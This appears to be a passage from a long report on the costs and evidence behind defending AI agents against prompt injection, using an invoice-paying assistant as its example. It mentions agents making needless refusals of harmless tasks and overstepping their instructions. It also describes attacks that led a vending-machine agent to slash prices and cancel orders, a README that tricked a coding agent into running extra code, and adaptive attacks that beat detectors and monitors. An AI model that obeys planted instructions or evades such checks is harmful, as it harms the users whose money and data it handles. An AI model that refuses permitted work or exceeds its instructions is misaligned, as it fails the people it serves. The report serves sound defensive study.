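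In each round, the training software picks a task, a defender, a place where an outsider could plant text, and a goal for the attacker, GPT-Red, such as getting the defender to send out a secret key. GPT-Red usually sees the user's latest message and the text that it may replace. It drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, reads what happened and revises. When it submits a final version, automated checks throw out any attack that alters something a real outsider couldn't change. The defender then continues its task with the attack in place. GPT-Red earns a reward if the defender follows the attack's instructions, and the defender earns one for resisting and finishing the user's task. The software then updates both models.

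Training GPT-Red took roughly as much total compute as OpenAI uses for the reinforcement-learning stage of one of its recent GPT-5 models. Wallace and colleagues give no dollar figure, but few organisations have that kind of budget. OpenAI then used GPT-Red to write attacks for training GPT-5.6.

GPT-Red is a strong attacker. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026), reports that it succeeded in 84% of the scenarios on a copy of IPI Arena with GPT-5.1 as the target, compared with 13% for human competitors. The scenarios were new to GPT-Red, although it had trained against earlier OpenAI models. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would never consider. They also tested it on a live agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents,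 order a new product worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order.

Only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models hardened with GPT-Red's attacks. This rate matters little for the invoice assistant, whose attacker is an outsider rather than the user. For indirect injections, TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives average success rates of 3.77% against Sol and, for the other two models in the family, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna.

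That makes indirect attacks on Sol about 75 times as likely to succeed as direct ones. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 18 indirect attempts for an even chance of success, compared with 1,386 direct attempts at a 0.05% success rate. Criminals would probably succeed less often because OpenAI keeps GPT-Red inside the company, but 18 emails is a small number to send.

### What developers publish about their models

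The most useful figures for an estimate like this are attack success rates by number of attempts. Anthropic has published some for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, which VentureBeat reported. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, with extended thinking on and no added safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate had risen to 78.6%. In a restricted coding environment, none of the 200 attempts against the same model succeeded. A single robustness score for a model can therefore mislead a deployer whose agent works in a different setting.

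Later Claude models did better when browsing the web. Without safeguards, attempts succeeded 50.7% of the time against Sonnet 4.6 and 31.5% against Opus 4.8, according to figures from Anthropic's May 2026 system card that VentureBeat reproduced. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes it as the company's most robust model yet on an external injection benchmark. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 as customers get it, with a filter that can hand a request to an older model. This setup is closer to what an attacker will face, but makes it hard to tell how much of the protection comes from training.

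OpenAI disclosed much less about GPT-5.5. As VentureBeat noted, the model's system card gave only one robustness score, for known attacks on connected services such as email, which fell to 0.963 from 0.998 for GPT-5.4. Known attacks are fixed. When Chen and colleagues let an attacker adapt over 800 attempts, the attacker broke 11.3% of AgentDojo scenarios.

In an early published effort at hardening, Google DeepMind (2025) fine-tuned Gemini on many scenarios in which an automated system wrote injections aimed at sensitive information. SecurityWeek reported that in a test with emails, the success rate of the TAP attack fell from 99.8% against Gemini 2.0 to 53.6% against Gemini 2.5. Stronger attackers have since done far better against hardened Gemini models; Chen and colleagues' attacker succeeded in 90% of AgentDojo scenarios against Gemini 3.1 Pro.

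A firm choosing a model for its invoice assistant can use the published figures to compare versions from a single developer, but not to rank one developer's models against another's, because the tests differ. Some count attempts and others count scenarios, the number of attempts ranges from one to 800, and only some tests include safeguards.

### Does hardening work only against the attacker used in training?

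A hardened model may have learned to recognise one attacker's methods without becoming safer in general. Meta-SecAlign's results fit this explanation well, since it was trained on a fixed template and withstands fixed attacks far better than adaptive ones. Wallace and colleagues ran into a related problem in early experiments, where an attacker trained against a single defender often settled on a narrow class of attacks. The defender would have had little else to learn from, which is partly why they used many defenders.

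SecPO stands up to the objection much better. Chen and colleagues trained it on attacks from PAIR and tested it with three attackers not used in training. The strongest evidence against the objection comes from the test with PISmith, which uses reinforcement learning to train a new attacker against each model. Even after training against the hardened Qwen model, PISmith broke only 1.8% of text cases within ten attempts, compared with 94.0% against Meta-SecAlign. The other two attackers, which are search-based, broke about 13% with 800 attempts, compared with more than 90% against Meta-SecAlign.

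The protection also carried over to new kinds of task. The training examples were all simple text tasks without agents or tools, and the Qwen model had trained only on attacks designed to fool Llama. It still resisted most attacks in AgentDojo. On DTaP-Bench, a set of 1,838 attacks on agents in fields such as medicine and finance, the success rate was 7.6%, compared with 45.9% for Meta-SecAlign. In another test, attackers who wrote their instructions on images achieved none of their three goals within 1,600 attempts.

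The evidence for GPT-5.6 is more mixed. Wallace and colleagues trained it on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They also held back entire datasets and every coding-agent task from training. On this unfamiliar material, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks. It resisted every attack in a collection that human competitors wrote in 2025, but they were attacking earlier models and had no chance to adapt to GPT-5.6.

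Outside tests are a better check. In the MetaPI tests described earlier, attacks on GPT-5.6 Luna succeeded more than 20% of the time, while OpenAI's own average for Luna was 2.94%. The gap suggests that a deployer shouldn't take the lower figure as the risk from every attacker, though it doesn't prove that Luna learned to resist only the kinds of attack GPT-Red uses, because the tests differ in their tasks and in how they count successes.

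Chen and colleagues examined 147 of the attacks that still beat SecPO and found that they often presented the attacker's action as a necessary step in the user's own task. In one case, the attacker wrote in a project's README file that the tests would pass only if the agent wrote and ran an extra program, which used an outdated and weak method of scrambling data. The agent did so and also finished the user's task. Attacks succeeded 12.3% of the time when the planted instruction closely resembled the user's task, compared with an average of 7.6% across the whole benchmark.

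An attack of this kind on the invoice assistant might be a polite note that the printer supplier has changed banks. It resembles the old forged-invoice fraud, and it is harder to train against because suppliers sometimes do change banks.

### Who pays, and how often

SecPO does well on Jervis's dollar-for-dollar comparison. If hardening costs $10,000 and makes each exploit about $260 to $1,300 more expensive, attackers' extra costs exceed the defender's spending after 8 to 39 exploits. A developer who reuses the released attacks spends about $112, which is less than the extra cost of one exploit.

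A program on the scale of GPT-Red looks worse on the same measure. Suppose, for illustration, that it cost $50 million and added $1,000 to the price of an exploit. Attackers would have to pay for 50,000 exploits before their extra spending matched OpenAI's. But the program is meant to protect OpenAI's users, and if there were 500 million of them, it would cost 10 cents per user. A developer of that size can find hardening worthwhile even if it spends far more than the hardening adds to attackers' costs.

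Attackers can spread their costs too. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 points out that an attacker doesn't have to target anyone in particular, since the same email can go to a thousand inboxes. If a $1,300 exploit works on a thousand firms, the search costs $1.30 per victim. A higher search price therefore mostly deters attacks on single, modest targets. Against mass attacks, it matters more that the search finds nothing, as in 73 of the 80 scenarios with SecPO.

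The defender has to pay for hardening again with each new model. OpenAI has used attacks from increasingly strong predecessors of GPT-Red in training since GPT-5.2. Attackers also have to repeat their search when a model changes, but this costs them much less.

Hardening can also make a model less useful, which affects users every day. SecPO seems to have largely avoided this: the hardened Qwen model completed 90.7% of AgentDojo's harmless tasks, compared with 89.7% for the original. OpenAI likewise reports that GPT-5.6's normal capabilities were unaffected. But Chen and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 completed only 70.0% of the harmless tasks in another benchmark, AgentDyn, compared with 83.3% for GPT-5.5. They attribute much of the shortfall to needless refusals. If an assistant refuses to pay one genuine invoice in ten, the bookkeeper may well switch to a less cautious product, and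 the developer's spending on security will no longer protect her.

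## What do safeguards around the model cost?

A firm that rents its model from OpenAI or Anthropic usually can't retrain it, but it can put safeguards around it. Developers pay for hardening once per model, while most safeguards burden the deployer on every task, through extra model calls, longer waits and jobs that the agent no longer finishes.

In their February 2026 survey, Wang and colleagues classified 41 published defenses against prompt injection, a few of which train the model. They found that 33 need extra computation, including 18 that call another language model. Ten need people to write rules or approve steps. The most common drawback, shared by 34 of the 41, is that they can't support tasks in which the agent has to decide what to do next from what it reads, such as following the setup instructions in a project's README file.

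### Detectors and filters

A detector is usually a small model trained on harmless text and known attacks. It reads each email before the invoice assistant does and holds back any that look suspicious. It is easy to add because the agent doesn't have to change, and it runs quickly. *ToolFence* (2026) timed several kinds of safeguard and found that detectors and defensive prompts slowed the agent least.

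If a detector catches a random share c of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, it multiplies the attacker's expected cost per success by 1 / (1 - c). A detector that stops nine in ten would raise the 48 cents of the MetaPI searches to $4.80. But an adaptive attacker's catches aren't random, because the search keeps the wordings that get past the detector.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 defenses against attackers who adapted to each one. Most of the defenses had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but the adaptive attacks raised most of the rates above 90%. The attacks came from automated searches, reinforcement learning and a contest with more than 500 human participants.

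Three of the four detectors tested, including Google's Model Armor, let through more than 90% of the adaptive attacks. The fourth, PIGuard, let through 71%. Defensive prompts, such as repeating the user's request after the outside text (prompt sandwiching), did no better. Fixed attacks succeeded against these prompts as little as 1% of the time, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time.

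MELON uses more compute than a detector and was little better at stopping attacks. It runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one. If the agent takes the same action in both runs, the outside text probably caused it, so MELON raises an alarm. In Wang and colleagues' tests on GPT-4o-mini, this nearly doubled the running time and used 2.1 times as many input tokens. Nasr and colleagues' search succeeded 76% of the time without information about the defense. When they gave the attacker full details of MELON, it wrote attacks that took effect only in the first run, and its success rate rose to 95%.

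These results show that an attacker can beat the defenses, but not how much that would cost. Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers plenty of computing, and their search against detectors had access to each detector's confidence score, which someone emailing an unfamiliar firm would not have. They still recommend detectors for stopping unsophisticated attacks.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) later tested defenses against an adaptive attacker that tried to extract secrets from a chatbot's instructions. An input filter that combined fixed patterns with a language model failed after 39 rounds of ten attacks each. The most durable defense that relied on a model lasted 277 rounds. A hard-coded filter on the chatbot's replies leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks.

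That last result follows partly from how the test was designed. The filter blocked replies that contained text from the secret instructions, and the scoring counted a leak only when such text appeared in the reply, so a secret spelled backwards could have passed the filter without being counted as a leak. Most of the team also works for Swept AI, which sells this kind of testing. Even so, a fixed check applies the same rule however a request is worded, and some of the stronger safeguards depend on this.

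### Separating trusted from untrusted data

CaMeL and FIDES are two designs meant to make the attacker's wording irrelevant. Both build on a pattern that Willison proposed in 2023, in which one model plans the work and can use tools but doesn't normally read outside text. A second model reads that text but can't use tools.

In CaMeL, the planning model turns the bookkeeper's request into a short program before it has seen any email:

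1. Find the latest bill from the printer supplier.
2. Have the second model copy out the amount and the account number.
3. Pay that amount to that account.

An email can't add a fourth step, because the planning model has already written the program and never reads the email.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe FIDES, which is more flexible. It labels every piece of data as trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and anything derived from several pieces takes the least trusted label among them. With ⊔ standing for "combined with":

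T ⊔ T = T, T ⊔ U = U, U ⊔ U = U

Once the planning model reads an untrusted email, its next decisions count as untrusted too, and ordinary software blocks any payment it tries to make. To avoid this, FIDES stores the email in a variable that the planning model can pass to a tool or to the second model without reading the contents. The planning model can still read the email if it has to, but it can then no longer take consequential actions by itself.

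A separate label lists who may see each piece of data. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one file and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may receive a summary of both. This stops an injected instruction from sending the firm's files to a stranger.

Neither design fully protects the account number. The attacker's email can't create a new payment, but it might fool the second model into copying the wrong account number for a real payment. A stricter rule could require every payment detail to come from a trusted source, but it would block the genuine bill along with the fraud, since the supplier's account number also arrived by email. To pay the bill, the assistant would need to look the number up in the firm's own records or ask the bookkeeper.

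Within those limits, the protection is strong. A standard attack from AgentDojo succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent and never against FIDES with its rules switched on, once Costa and colleagues had removed cases that the benchmark misjudged. The rules in FIDES don't depend on an attack's wording, so a test with a fixed attack is better evidence for them than it would be for a detector. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested CaMeL and DRIFT, another design that isolates the planner, with adaptive attacks. These succeeded less than 5% of the time against each, though the protected agents completed fewer tasks.

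The largest drawback is that the agent completes fewer tasks. With GPT-4o as the model, the ordinary agent completed 98.8% of AgentDojo's harmless banking tasks, and FIDES completed 52.5%. On office tasks, completion fell from 75% to 59%. Some of this drop occurs because the model handles variables poorly, and Costa and colleagues found that a stronger model, OpenAI's o1, came close to what a person could achieve under the same rules. The rest is harder to recover because the right next step in 44% of the banking tasks depends on the content of the outside text.

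CaMeL has performed worse in other teams' tests. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks, while SecureClaw completed 59. *AgentSys* (2026) also reports a 30% completion rate for CaMeL. Both papers promote rival systems, and CaMeL's performance depends on how it is set up. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) explains that the planning model has to write code to handle a tool's output before seeing any, so someone must first document the format of everything each tool returns. The paper considers this a modest, one-time job.

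CaMeL also makes the agent slower. In the *ToolFence* tests, the average task took 81.7 seconds instead of 6.3, mainly because CaMeL calls the model repeatedly to write and rewrite code. Estimates of its token use vary widely. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that the median task on GPT-4o needed 2.8 times as many input tokens with CaMeL as without it. *AttriGuard* (2026) found that average input tokens on Gemini 2.5 Flash rose more than tenfold, from about 11,900 to 126,600, while output tokens rose from about 800 to 22,700.

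Even at the higher estimate, CaMeL costs little. At an assumed 30 cents per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens, it would raise the cost of a task from 0.6 cents to 9.5 cents. A firm that pays 200 bills a month would spend an extra $18. Agents that operate a computer through its screen cost more to protect. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports $5.40 in model fees for a run of 17 tasks with up to five tries at each. That is 32 cents per task, and adding a consistency check raised it to 68 cents. For most firms, the extra $18 would matter much less than the time a bookkeeper would spend doing half the bank work herself.

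### Human approval

In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), several of whom also worked on FIDES, object to that way of counting. They point out that the ordinary agent's high completion rate was measured with the agent free to act without permission, whereas many real products ask the user before each consequential step. A fair comparison would give both agents the same protection and count how often each has to ask.

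In tests with OpenAI's o3-mini on AgentDojo, the ordinary agent needed a person's approval for every consequential action, about 48 approvals across the tasks it completed. FIDES needed approval only when an action broke a rule, about 19 times, and completed a similar share of the tasks. With no approvals allowed, the ordinary agent completed 24.3% of the tasks and FIDES completed 50.1%. Prudentia, an improved version of FIDES that tells the planning model the rules, completed 59.1%.

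Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a piece of text. If an email lists ten tasks, the user can endorse it once instead of approving ten actions. This takes less of the user's attention but makes a mistake more serious, because if the endorsed email contains an attack hidden in white text, the attack can control everything the agent does afterwards.

The main limit here is the bookkeeper's attention. If she spends 30 seconds checking each of 200 payments a month, that takes 100 minutes, or $50 at $30 an hour, nearly three times the cost of the extra computing for CaMeL. She may also approve payments without really checking them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of the permission requests they see. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness.

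A controlled study by the company had more worrying results. The company inserted a dangerous command, disguised as a routine request, into the coding sessions of 1,053 paid testers. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, and only about 5% of the time after 50 or more earlier requests. By the formula above, stopping 13.6% of attacks raises the attacker's cost per success by only 16%, and stopping 5% raises it by 5%.

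Approval therefore works best when the agent seldom asks for it. If the bookkeeper only has to approve payments to new accounts, and there are five a month, she has time to phone each supplier. She also needs to see the right information. Kolluri and colleagues note that in their design an attacker can't block the approval request but might still influence what it shows her. They leave the design of a safer screen to later work.

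### Live monitoring

A monitor watches what the agent does and can stop an action or raise an alarm. Some monitors replace the reviewer with a second model. Anthropic now does this by default in Claude Code, where a classifier checks each risky action before it runs. In the same controlled study, the classifier caught the dangerous command 89% of the time. At that rate, each successful attack would cost about nine times as much, unless attackers learned to fool the classifier, as they did with the detectors that Nasr and colleagues tested.

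Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warns of a small increase in token use, cost and delay. According to Anthropic figures cited in Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion*, the classifier also wrongly blocked 0.4% of actions in real traffic and missed 17% of the actions in which the agent had overstepped its instructions. The missed actions came from an overeager agent, and a determined attacker might evade the classifier more often.

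More thorough checking takes more time and computation. Task Shield, for example, has a language model compare every tool call and its result with the user's request. Wang and colleagues found that Task Shield tripled the running time and used 78% more input tokens.

Using a model to read every security event on a network can be very expensive. *BlueSTAR* (Boboila, Cadet et al., 2026) presents a defense for networks that include both office computers and industrial equipment, and examines the alternative of having a model read every event. The test network had only ten office machines and six industrial controllers, but it produced events at a rate of 234,000 tokens per second, or about 7.4 trillion a year. Reading them all with Claude Opus 4.7 would cost $37 million a year. The model would also fall behind, because it could process only about 63,000 tokens per second.

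BlueSTAR uses ordinary software to filter events before the model sees them. The software searches for signs of an attack, groups the events it finds by the account or machine responsible, and gives the model a short report once a minute. This cuts the yearly cost with Opus 4.7 to about $2,000. With GPT-4o-mini, a much cheaper model, the yearly cost falls from $1.1 million to $60.

Filtering improved the decisions as well. During a live attack, GPT-4o-mini proposed 469 actions when it read the raw events, and only 18 were correct. In 313 cases it proposed cutting off the defender's own machine. With the filtered reports it proposed four actions, all correct. But a model can't respond to anything the filter leaves out, and the $2,000 covers model calls, not the people who write and maintain the filter.

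An invoice assistant produces far less to read than a network does. The undefended agent in the AttriGuard tests used about 12,700 tokens per task. At $5 per million tokens, the price that the $37 million implies, a second model could read that for about 6 cents, or $13 a month for 200 bills. Timing is a harder problem than cost, because a monitor that reads the log an hour later may find the theft after the money has gone.

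### Limits on what the agent may do

Detectors, reviewers and monitors have to recognise an attack, but a limit on the agent's authority works even if the attack goes unnoticed. For example, the firm might set up its payment software to pay only accounts on a list the assistant can't edit, and to hold every other payment until a person approves it.

Hardening the model only lowers the chance that each attempt works, so an attacker who keeps trying may still get through. If software outside the model blocks the payment, that chance is zero however many attempts the attacker makes. Cheaper model calls don't help the attacker, because no wording will get the payment through.

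Tigera's *AI Red Team Agents Automate Attacks on your AI Agents* applies the argument to the findings of commercial testing tools. In case after case, "the agent was persuaded, and the environment obeyed." A hold on transfers works no matter how the agent was persuaded, whereas fixing the prompt blocks only one form of persuasion. Tigera sells software that enforces such holds, but the reasoning doesn't depend on its product.

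Limits can also add little overhead. *Taxonomy, Evaluation and Exploitation of IPI-Centric LLM Agent Defense Frameworks* (2025) found that rules written by hand in advance add almost no time or tokens, because ordinary code can check them. Progent uses such rules to limit which tools the agent may call and with what arguments. ToolFence plans the expected calls and consults a model only when a call departs from the plan. *Think Twice Before You Act* (2026) compares Progent with slower designs. The table compares these measurements with those for the other safeguards. The tests used different models and tasks, so only large differences are meaningful.

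| Safeguard | How it works | Running time (no safeguard = 1) | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | checks calls against written rules | 0.8 | Wang and colleagues |
| Progent | checks calls against written rules | 1.2 | *Think Twice Before You Act* |
| ToolFence | checks calls against a plan | 1.6 | *ToolFence* |
| MELON | runs the agent twice and compares | 1.9 | Wang and colleagues |
| Task Shield | has a model check every call | 3.1 | Wang and colleagues |
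| DRIFT | isolates the planner and enforces rules | 7.3 | *Think Twice Before You Act* |
| CaMeL | plans before reading outside text | 13.0 | *ToolFence* |
| CaMeL | plans before reading outside text | 14.4 | *AttriGuard* |

Wang and colleagues explain that Progent's figure is 0.8 because it refused so many tasks early on that it finished sooner than an unprotected agent. Their tests focus on tasks in which the agent must act on what it reads, and Progent completed fewer than 30% of them. On AgentDojo, where most tasks are more predictable, *SecureClaw* reports that Progent completed 59 of 97.

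Someone also has to write the rules and keep them up to date. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that sandboxes, which confine an agent to a closed-off part of a computer, are safe but need configuring for every new capability. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) write in *SecInfer* that loose rules leave room for attacks, while tight ones raise so many false alarms that users may give up on the system. For the invoice assistant, a good rule might take the firm an hour to set up and cause a short delay whenever it takes on a new supplier. A general-purpose assistant that books travel, edits files and answers email has no such obvious list of what to allow.

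Limits also don't stop an attacker from misusing what the agent is still allowed to do. Wang and colleagues tested five kinds of attack. The defenses Progent and MELON almost eliminated two of them, in which the attacker gets the agent to call a forbidden tool or exceed the authority the user gave it. They made no significant difference to the other three, in which the agent uses a permitted tool but the attacker has changed a detail such as the amount, invented a fact that the decision depends on, or corrupted a calculation.

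An attacker who can't add an account to the firm's list might still get the assistant to pay a genuine supplier twice, or to pay for goods that haven't arrived, against the bookkeeper's instructions. Both payments would go to accounts on the list, but a dishonest supplier would gain from them. Stolen information can also leave by permitted routes. Anthropic warns users of Claude Code that a sandboxed agent with network access can still leak any data it can read and alter any project files it has permission to change.

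Some agents have little authority to remove. Liu and colleagues give the example of a system that summarises product reviews. It makes no payments and calls no tools, so a rule about actions has nothing to block, but a planted instruction can still make it tell shoppers that a good product is useless.

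## How much testing does it take to show that an agent is secure?

A firm that has chosen a hardened model and limited what its invoice assistant may do will still want to know how often attacks succeed. Measuring this usually costs more than attacking, because an attacker can stop at the first email that works, and finding one may take only a few dollars of searching. A tester who runs the same search and finds nothing knows only that this search failed. To call the assistant secure, the tester also needs evidence about how it would handle emails that nobody has written yet.

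### The arithmetic of a clean result

Suppose the assistant obeys the attacker in a share p of tests, and that the tests are independent. The chance that it passes all n of them is (1 - p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 - p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 - 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about -3. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) traces the rule to Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983). Showing a bound of 1% takes 299 clean tests, and showing a bound of 0.05% takes 5,990.

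At a 0.05% success rate, an attacker likewise needs 5,990 attempts for a 95% chance of success. But the attacker can stop at the first success, which takes 2,000 attempts on average, while the tester has to finish all 5,990.

The 95% is a property of the test. It means that if the agent's true attack success rate were above 0.05%, fewer than one in twenty such tests would record no successful attacks.

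Even an agent that fails 0.025% of the time, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of getting through 5,990 tests without a failure. If the tester allows one failure, establishing the same bound takes about 9,490 tests. An agent that passes may still be unsafe against an attacker who can make thousands of attempts.

Kaur, who works for the security company APIsec, also calculates how much a clean result should change someone's mind. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to either 0.1% or 0.05% of prompts, and a tester gets no harmful answers from 520 prompts, the number in the jailbreak benchmark AdvBench. That result is 0.77 times as likely at the higher rate as at the lower one, so it barely shifts the odds. By the same method, cutting the odds that the rate is 0.05% rather than 0.025% by a factor of ten takes about 9,200 clean tests.

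### What 20 million runs would cost

This covers one kind of attack on one kind of task. A general office assistant might have 100 workflows, such as paying bills or booking travel, and Damianakis and Psounis used a list of 34 attack techniques. Establishing the 0.05% bound separately for every combination would take 34 × 100 × 5,990 clean runs, or about 20 million.

The price of a run depends on how much text the agent reads and writes. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang et al., 2026), a paper on finding injections and training agents to resist them, reports a measurement of about 14,000 tokens per banking task in AgentDojo. *ASPIRE* (He, Mitra et al., 2026), which presents a Google system for finding weaknesses in agents, reports costs that imply about $1.20 per million tokens with GPT-5.6 Luna. At that rate, a run costs about 1.7 cents, which the table rounds up to 2 cents.

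| Claim, at 95% confidence | Clean runs needed | Cost at 2 cents per run |
|---|---|---|
| At most 1%, one technique, one workflow | 299 | $6 |
| At most 0.05%, one technique, one workflow | 5,990 | $120 |
| At most 0.05%, each of 34 techniques, one workflow | 204,000 | $4,100 |
| At most 0.05%, each of 34 techniques, each of 100 workflows | 20.4 million | $407,000 |
| The same, with 95% confidence in all 3,400 bounds at once | 75.6 million | $1.5 million |
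| At most 0.05%, each pair of techniques, each of 100 workflows | 336 million | $6.7 million |

The $407,000 estimate could be much too low. With 3,400 separate tests, some insecure combinations will pass by chance. If the true rate were exactly 0.05% in every combination, about 170 would still pass. Preventing this takes about 22,250 runs per combination instead of 5,990. Real attacks also mix techniques. Damianakis and Psounis note that a typical hand-written template combines three, although their own sweep tried one at a time. The last row of the table therefore accounts for the 561 possible pairs of the 34 techniques.

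Even the number 34 depends partly on how techniques are grouped. It comes from *SoK* (2026), a taxonomy of injection techniques that also discusses another team's list of 35, grouped differently. Testing the taxonomy's 132 finer categories instead would take 79 million runs.

Longer tasks and more expensive models raise the cost of each run. AgentDojo's travel tasks used about 42,000 tokens per run, and ASPIRE's costs with Gemini 3.7 Flash imply a price of about $3.80 per million tokens. At that price, one run costs about 16 cents and 20 million runs cost about $3.2 million. The tester also has to write a new attack for each run, because sending the same email 5,990 times does not count as 5,990 independent tests. These figures exclude staff time and the cost of starting again after a failure.

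Other assumptions make the figure too high. AutoPI's full sweep against Qwen took 96 GPU-hours for 305,400 attempts, so 20 million attempts would cost about $13,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. A tester could also pool results across workflows, assuming that an agent that ignores a fake error message while paying bills will probably ignore it while filing receipts. If the payment software refuses every account that isn't on the firm's list, the tester can check that rule directly and skip the thousands of emails that ask for a transfer to an unlisted account.

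A stronger attacker may reduce the testing needed more than any of these. Kaur describes an attack campaign that breaks 90% of insecure systems and 10% of secure ones. If it fails, the odds that the system is insecure fall ninefold. Getting the same result in the comparison of 0.1% with 0.05% would take about 4,400 clean prompts. The campaign's two break rates are illustrative, and a tester has to know both. If the campaign also broke 90% of secure systems, its failure would give no evidence about whether a system is secure.

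### Attacks that the test leaves out

The 3/n bound applies only to attacks like those in the sample. It requires each test to be a random draw from the attacks that the agent will meet, but an attacker deliberately searches for emails that the tester didn't think of. For example, a hundred thousand more runs of the fixed attack on the Meta-SecAlign version of Qwen would have measured its 2.2% failure rate more precisely but wouldn't have revealed the 78.8% rate that an adaptive attacker reached.

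Kaur therefore asks for more than a large enough sample. The test inputs should also resemble what the system will meet in use, and passing should reflect a general ability to resist attacks rather than familiarity with the test. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) studies statistical guarantees for agents that carry out multi-step tasks, and warns that such guarantees rest on assumptions that audits don't test. Changing these assumptions can change the guarantee substantially.

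Technique coverage addresses part of this problem. Suppose the invoice assistant resists 99.9% of emails that claim to come from the boss, but only 60% of those that imitate an error message from the payment software. A test without any fake error messages will report 99.9%, no matter how many runs it includes. Damianakis and Psounis put this as an inequality. If R is the share of scenarios in which the agent survives the best attack of a given kind, then

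lowest R among the kinds tested ≥ lowest R among all kinds

An agent's measured robustness equals its actual robustness only if the test includes a kind of attack that works at least as well against the agent as any other. Otherwise the test overstates the agent's robustness.

The gap can be large even when the attacker adapts. Damianakis and Psounis cite a Google test in which Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood 150 attempts by a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios. When the attacker was limited to one technique, disguising planted text as a separate turn in the conversation, the model held out in only 36%. The general attacker could use that technique too, but evidently didn't explore it thoroughly.

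The benchmarks that researchers usually use to evaluate defenses are narrower still. According to Damianakis and Psounis, they include only two to four of the taxonomy's six broad classes of technique. In their own sweep, they found working attacks against Qwen in all six.

### When more attacks make a weaker defense

Coverage also matters when developers use the attacks from a test to train the next model. In November 2026, the PIPETTE paper compared two automated attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, on 560 practice tasks. Against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, PISmith broke 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 successful attacks, while RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and collected 4,282.

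He and colleagues then trained a copy of the model on each collection and attacked both copies with three methods not used in training. They used 40 tasks from AgentDojo and counted the worst result of the three. When they trained with reinforcement learning, the attacks hijacked the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection in 47.5% of the tasks, compared with 27.5% for the copy trained on RL-Hammer's.

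The team repeated the comparison with a Llama model and with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to copy the actions it would take without the attack. The table also includes PIPETTE's own attacker.

| Model and training method | Tasks hijacked (of 40) after training on RL-Hammer's attacks | After PISmith's | After PIPETTE's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
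| Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised fine-tuning | 6 | 8 | 2 |

PISmith's collection was larger for both models, yet it produced the weaker defense in three of the four setups. But three of the four differences are only one or two tasks, and the fourth, 19 against 11, falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance if the two results are treated as independent samples. The 40 tasks were also unusually hard, since the team chose tasks where simple attacks had already worked on the original Qwen model. The comparison is good evidence that a larger collection doesn't necessarily give a better defense, but weak evidence that PISmith's attacks are generally worse for training.

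The likely explanation is that the attacker models repeat themselves. Once a model finds a trick that works, such as telling the agent that the user's task is already finished, it earns more reward by reusing the trick than by looking for another. Both tools encourage variety, but they measure it by differences in the text. RL-Hammer's developers found that their attacker could satisfy such a check by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant sentences.

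PIPETTE rewards new techniques instead. One language model describes how each successful attack works, and software condenses the descriptions into a list of 32 basic strategies. Another model then scores, from 0 to 1, how fully the known strategies explain a new attack. The attacker earns a bonus of

(1 if the attack succeeds, otherwise 0) × (1 - score)

A reworded copy of an old trick scores close to 1 and earns almost no bonus. The software rebuilds the list every 25 training steps, so the attacker can't keep earning the bonus for the same trick.

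With this reward, PIPETTE collected 8,299 successful attacks against Qwen, more than either rival, and its collection produced the strongest defense in all four setups. A large collection therefore isn't harmful in itself. He and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that poor coverage was the only cause of the earlier result, and that nobody has checked the scoring model against human judgments.

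Some independent support comes from a study that Damianakis and Psounis describe, in which adding attacks that clustered around two templates to a model's training raised the success rate of an unfamiliar kind of attack from 25.7% to 30.7%. Zorz (2026) suggests in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that customers told that an agent has faced thousands of successful attacks should ask how many were the same attack.

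PIPETTE's tests also show how quickly thorough testing gets expensive. Its two adaptive attacks each used about 250 attempts per task. Running both on all 420 tasks in the team's larger test set would have taken up to 209,160 runs for each model and defense, or about $4,200 at 2 cents per run, so the team tested only 40 tasks. In one of those tests, the attacker never succeeded against Llama trained with PIPETTE's full method. Even if the 40 tasks were a random sample, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate as high as 7.2%.

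### Counting weaknesses instead of successes

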